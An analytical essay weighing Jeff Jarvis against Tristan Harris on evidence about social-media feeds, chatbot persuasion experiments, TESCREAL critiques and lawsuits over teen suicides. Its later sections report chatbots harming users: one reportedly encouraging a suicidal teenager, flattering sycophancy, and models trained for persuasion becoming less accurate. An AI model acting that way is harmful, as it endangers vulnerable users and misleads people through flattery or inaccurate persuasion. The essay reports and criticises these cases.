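The best evidence on feeds and politics comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 US election. In a study published in Science in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for a random selection of consenting users for three months. The experiment included 23,391 people on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms (roughly a fifth less on Facebook), but they were no less polarized and no better informed about politics. In a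 companion study in Nature, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Among 23,377 Facebook users, this had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including dislike of the other party.

These results support Jarvis on politics. Harris had told Wiblin that the "shredding" of a shared reality was among the harms that worried him most, but researchers partly reversed the supposed cause and people's views didn't change. The drop in time spent, however, is what Harris would predict, and it shows that the algorithm holds people's attention. Jarvis appears to describe the same finding in his book, though Christianity Today's reviewer thought he didn't much welcome it.

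The experiments also have limits that matter for Harris's claims. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in Science in 2024 that Facebook had changed its standard feed during the study, using emergency measures that reduced untrustworthy news, so the baseline for comparison was an algorithm that showed less of it than usual. Harris had said in December 2020 that Facebook clamped down before the election about as hard as it ever had. Changing one person's feed for three months also can't undo years of use, or show how politicians and newspapers would behave if everybody's feed changed.

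A later experiment gives Harris more support. During the 2024 campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people, showing them either more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. They reported in Science in 2025 that ten days of this shifted people's feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but it came quickly and from reranking alone.

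Harris's claim that social media produced "the most anxious and depressed generation of our lifetime" goes far beyond the evidence. Luisa Fassi and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of more than a million adolescents for JAMA Pediatrics in 2024. Among adolescents with clinical conditions, symptoms such as anxiety and depression correlated at 0.08 with time spent on social media and 0.12 with how intensely they engaged with it, and the results for other adolescents were similar. Squaring those correlations shows that social media use accounts for at most about 1.5 percent of the differences in symptoms. Even that may not be an effect of social media, because unhappy teenagers may go online more.

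Experiments can avoid that problem. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid about 35,000 adult users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and the rest for one. In a 2025 working paper, they reported that the longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect.

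Jarvis was too quick to call the idea that social media caused teenagers' troubles "ridiculous", since there is probably some harm and it may be larger for some groups. But Harris told the TED audience that people had first dismissed his concerns as a new moral panic, and that "then the data started rolling in". He cited no data, and the data mostly show small effects. His defenders could reply that small effects add up across three billion users, and that an experiment on individuals misses what happens when a whole school is on Instagram. Both points are reasonable, but neither is evidence of a catastrophe.

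### Whether chatbots persuade as feeds do

The AI warning could be right even if the social media warning had been entirely wrong, because a feed algorithm picks from what other people have posted, while a chatbot writes its own arguments and answers objections. Experiments with chatbots are therefore the closest tests of "AlphaPersuade", Raskin's imaginary persuasion machine.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these and published it in Science in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed people's views roughly 41 percent more than a short written message did. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the average shift was about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up on some of the conversations, more than a third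 of the effect remained a month later. Special training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive but also less accurate.

This study gives Harris considerable support. Jarvis dismissed the idea of an AI that influences people as "mystical", but ordinary chatbots influenced tens of thousands of people in the study. Developers could also increase that influence by training for it, much as Raskin had predicted. The conflict between persuasion and accuracy looks like the kind of perverse incentive that Harris has described since his time at Google.

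The way the chatbots persuaded people supports Jarvis more. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one point on average, so persuasion depended little on the kind of personal model Harris calls a voodoo doll. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or at least claims that sounded like them. Francesco Salvi and colleagues did find a larger benefit from personal information in a 2025 study of 900 people in Nature Human Behaviour. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about the person, it raised the odds of agreement by 81 percent compared with a human opponent. Their experiment was far smaller, so Hackenburg's result probably deserves more weight, but the question is still open.

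People also resist more when they already have firm opinions. In a study published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and the one for Trump moved her likely voters about 1.5 points toward him. The researchers put the larger effect at about four times that of typical television advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points. These effects could decide a close election if enough people had such conversations, but they don't suggest that 2024 was "the last human election". The researchers paid participants to take part, and a campaign would first have to get voters who dislike its candidate to talk to its chatbot.

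Much of "The AI Dilemma" doesn't depend on political persuasion. In his November 2025 interview, Harris said that a friend's mother had phoned him two days earlier because her daughter had just called in tears to say that a man was holding her hostage for money. The daughter was safe, and Harris concluded that a scammer had used AI to imitate her voice.

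## Which harms matter and who is responsible for them

Jarvis thinks people should worry about the sort of harm done by a scammer who uses AI to imitate a daughter's voice. In his post *Demote the doomsters*, he wrote that AI carries "real, present-tense risks". He listed bias, fraud, harm to the workers who clean training data, damage to the environment, and anthropomorphization, or leading people to treat a program as a person. He objected to the Science paper on extreme risks partly because it passed too quickly over these harms before turning to doom.

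### Jarvis's alternative

Jarvis credits the list to the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that language models stitch words together without understanding them. He wants journalists and politicians to hear from these researchers, and from the humanities and social sciences, before the people who build AI. In *Artificial general bullshit*, he complained that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who warns of catastrophe, was all over the media while the four researchers were not. He has since become editor of a Bloomsbury Academic book series on AI and humanity, whose first authors include a specialist in algorithmic ethics and a professor of AI and English.

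Jarvis prefers continuing discussion and research to fixed statutes. He wants AI models to be open, so that small companies can compete and outsiders can check whether developers follow the rules. He thinks foolproof guardrails are impossible, because nobody can predict every bad use of a machine that people can ask to do anything, but he still wants developers to try to build in safety.

Jarvis compares AI to the printing press, which Gutenberg could not have designed to prevent its use for propaganda or witch hunts. Authorities first punished printers, beheading or burning some of them, then held booksellers responsible, and eventually authors. Jarvis thinks that making AI developers answer for everything anyone does with their models would repeat the mistake of punishing printers. It would also help the richest companies, since they can afford the insurance.

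He therefore holds users mostly responsible, with some exceptions. His favorite example is a New York lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *Journalism and AI*, he told the Senate that the judge had blamed human misuse, not the technology. But in 2023 he wrote that it "could be unfair" to blame users who don't know that the program may mislead them. After the Senate hearing, he acknowledged that a company might be responsible for how it presents an application. Google, for instance, had put its chatbot Bard next to its search engine, which may have led Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen to trust Bard as he would a search engine.

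The lawyer is an easy case for Jarvis because checking citations is part of a lawyer's job, but we can learn little from it about users who are children.

### TESCREAL and the uses of doom

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to radically improve humans), extropianism (an early, very optimistic form of it), singularitarianism (the expectation that superhuman machines will soon transform the world), cosmism (spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism (here an online community devoted to reasoning better), effective altruism, and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority).

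Jarvis goes through most of these in his November 2026 glossary, arguing that AI leaders give ordinary words their own meanings. He writes that "future" means next year or the next election to most people, but to longtermists it means the 10^54 people who might one day live, many of them as software. This worries him because those potential lives could outweigh any present injustice. Raising the chance that they will exist by only one in 10^40 would be worth 10^14 lives in expectation, more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today.

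This is a reasonable objection to one kind of longtermist argument, but it doesn't apply to most warnings about extinction. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within 20 years has reason to worry without considering future generations, because the deaths would include eight billion people alive today.

In *Demote the doomsters*, Jarvis repeats his charge that talk of doom is self-promotion. He paraphrases the message as a claim that the speaker's machine could destroy worlds, followed by "So invest in me. And let me write the laws". However, a self-serving warning can still be true.

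Parts of the glossary argue by association. Jarvis quotes a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, guessed that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Jarvis calls such thinking a bridge to eugenics. Many people would reject Amodei's guess, but it has nothing to do with breeding better humans, and anyone who divides a health budget between adults and infants has to make a similar comparison.

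### Whether the label fits Harris

Harris does not seem to hold the views that TESCREAL describes. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), he objected that people in the AI labs want to build a god that "supersedes and replaces humanity", and he traced this to an "ego-religious intuition". Jarvis could have made the same objection. Harris said he wanted technology to serve people as a cello or a piano does, which is nearly the opposite of transhumanism. His argument also does not depend on the far future, since he talks mostly about jobs, weapons, children and elections in the next few years.

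Harris's links to the movement are social. He has spoken of attending an effective altruism conference, he relied on a survey from a group that took money from funders concerned with existential risk, and he appears alongside people who expect extinction. Weiss-Blatt, reviewing *The AI Doc* for Techdirt in 2026, treated his endorsement of the film as a warning sign and concluded that "the doomers" had got their panic into it. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, opens by complaining that journalists keep giving a platform to people in the TESCREAL movement, and names Nick Bostrom, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon and Nate Soares, but not Harris. The label applies to Harris only by association. His absence from a list of four proves little, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

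A better criticism is that Harris makes the companies' products sound more capable than they are. He told Williamson that AI is already better at military strategy than the best generals, citing chess, Go and StarCraft, and the use of AI to direct troops and choose targets in the war in Iran. Armies do use AI for targeting, but that doesn't show that it is better at strategy than a general, and the claim could help companies sell software to the Pentagon.

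Jarvis's complaint about who gets heard partly applies to Harris too. Harris came from Google and has neither built large language models nor studied them as a scholar, yet his warnings get far more airtime than the Stochastic Parrots paper.

### The glossary's "doomers"

Harris falls outside the glossary's opening definition of a doomer, but Jarvis doesn't keep to that definition. Later in the glossary, he calls Eliezer Yudkowsky the "primary prophet" of a variant of doomerism, even though Yudkowsky doesn't build AI and wants everyone to stop building it.

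Jarvis also misstates Yudkowsky's proposal, writing that Yudkowsky would have AI "destroyed with thermonuclear weapons" if people don't stop it. In a 2023 essay for Time, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs, and for governments to be willing to bomb a data center that violated the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. That position is extreme, but he did not propose using nuclear weapons to destroy AI.

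If Yudkowsky counts as a doomer, the word covers at least some outside critics, and it is less clear that it excludes Harris. The two may still differ, since Jarvis describes Yudkowsky as loving the idea of superhuman AI and fearing only that people will build it badly, while Harris shows no love for the idea.

Jarvis also contrasts doomers, "the bad guys", with the safety hawks and child-safety advocates of the midterms. Harris's organization has spent two years helping parents sue chatbot companies, so it would seem to belong among the child-safety advocates. "Safety hawks" would normally include people who fear losing control of AI, a fear Jarvis mocked in 2024. On a natural reading, Harris is now on Jarvis's side. Jarvis does not seem to have said so, and he has not withdrawn his earlier objections to a paper whose authors included outsiders such as Harari.

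### The Center's lawsuits

The Center's recent work is much closer to Jarvis's list of present harms than "The AI Dilemma" was. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Two weeks after she sued, Harris discussed the case on his podcast with one of Garcia's lawyers and Camille Carlton, the Center's policy director (transcript in Center for Humane Technology, *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?*, 2024).

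The Center also took part in the litigation. According to its *Litigation Case Study* on Character.AI, it advised Garcia's lawyers as an expert consultant, researched how the product worked, and helped shape the argument that the race to AGI had produced a chatbot with few safeguards. Tech Justice Law, a legal nonprofit that represented Garcia and several Texas families, says the Center had the same role in the families' suit. In August 2025, the Center helped Matthew and Maria Raine launch their case against OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The Center is therefore an interested party, and its accounts of the cases need checking against the court record.

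The Center's case study on Character.AI, which advertised "AI that feels alive", emphasizes the harm of designing a chatbot to seem human. Its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI adds sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Jarvis had made a similar complaint in 2024, when he cited the "saccharine voice" of GPT-4o as an example of anthropomorphization. The Raines accuse OpenAI of releasing that model despite concerns about flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Neither case study discusses bias, data workers or the environment, which matter a lot to Jarvis.

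They differ more over remedies. When the Raines sued, Carlton said in a Tech Justice Law press release that AI companies "must be held liable when their products cause harm". According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the Raines want damages, age verification and parental controls. They also want OpenAI to delete models trained on minors' conversations that it collected without proper safeguards. Jarvis hopes for voluntary covenants and warns against making developers liable for whatever people do with their models.

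So far the courts have decided very little. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of the filings, found that as of October 25 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which would have given it constitutional protection. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age verification, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The Center overstates this ruling when it says she "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case, because she left them free to challenge her jurisdiction again later.

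That challenge never mattered because Garcia settled and dismissed her case for good on October 15, 2026. The Texas families' case ended six days later. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy on October 12. OpenAI still faces many lawsuits. Eight state attorneys general sued it on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), and by December 1 it faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

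### The printing press and a suicidal teenager

Jarvis wrote his 2023 and 2024 posts before Garcia sued, and her case challenges his analogy. According to screenshots in her complaint, described in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, a Character.AI chatbot asked Setzer whether he had been considering suicide. When he mentioned his fear of a painful death, the chatbot told him this was not a good reason to hold back.

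A printing press copies words that someone has already written, but the company's software composed the character's messages to Setzer. Setzer typed only his own side of the conversation. A stranger may have written the character's description, since users had created most of the characters on the platform. In Jarvis's own history of print, responsibility ended up with authors, and the company is the nearest thing to an author here.

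The maker of a printing press also loses control of it after the sale, while a chatbot company runs every conversation on computers it controls and can change the product overnight. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* notes that Character.AI raised its minimum age from 13 to 18 in October 2025. In the Raine case, the Center says self-harm flags on Adam's account rose tenfold and that ChatGPT kept the conversation going. If that is true, OpenAI's systems had detected the danger, so the difficulty of predicting every misuse does not excuse the company.

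The impossibility of foolproof guardrails doesn't settle what a company owes its users either. The families argue that the products were not reasonably safe, and reasonable safety is a much lower standard than being foolproof. A carmaker is responsible for brakes that fail, even though it isn't responsible for every drunk driver. The Center isn't asking for the liability for everything that Jarvis argues against.

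Harris told Williamson that he wants attention on the design, "not just how people are using it", and compared designers to engineers, who know the physics that keeps a bridge up. His analogy also has problems, because nobody can calculate what a sentence will do to a lonely teenager the way engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear.

Jarvis does not seem to have said how his principle applies to these deaths, but he could make a good reply by comparing only the underlying model, not the application, to a printing press. He already accepts that Google might be responsible for presenting Bard in a misleading way, and a company that markets a companion to 13-year-olds as "AI that feels alive" has done something worse. On this view, Character.AI could be liable, but a developer who publishes an open model that strangers build on would not be. The distinction is less useful for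 ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the model and the application.

He could also point out that a tragic case doesn't show how much harm a product does overall. The Center put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in September 2025. At the global suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 63,000 of those users would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits don't show whether it raises that number, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Heavy liability might also push companies to end any conversation that touches on suicide, including the ones that help. The suicide figures are a strong argument against calling chatbots a public health disaster on present evidence, but a weaker defense in an individual case, where the question is how the product responded to one person and whether its maker took reasonable care.

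OpenAI's defense is close to Jarvis's general principle. In a filing quoted by Futurism, its lawyers attributed Adam Raine's death, so far as it had any "cause", to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. They say that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. If that is true, it supports Jarvis's view that determined users will defeat guardrails. But more than 100 referrals would also mean more than 100 signs that something was wrong. And if Jarvis distrusts talk of doom because it serves AI companies, he should be equally wary of blaming users, which serves those companies at least as well.

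His worry that liability will entrench the richest companies has some support, since Character.AI is bankrupt and OpenAI is not. But Character.AI also struggled to make money, and its founders and dozens of employees had left for Google in 2024, before Garcia sued (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).
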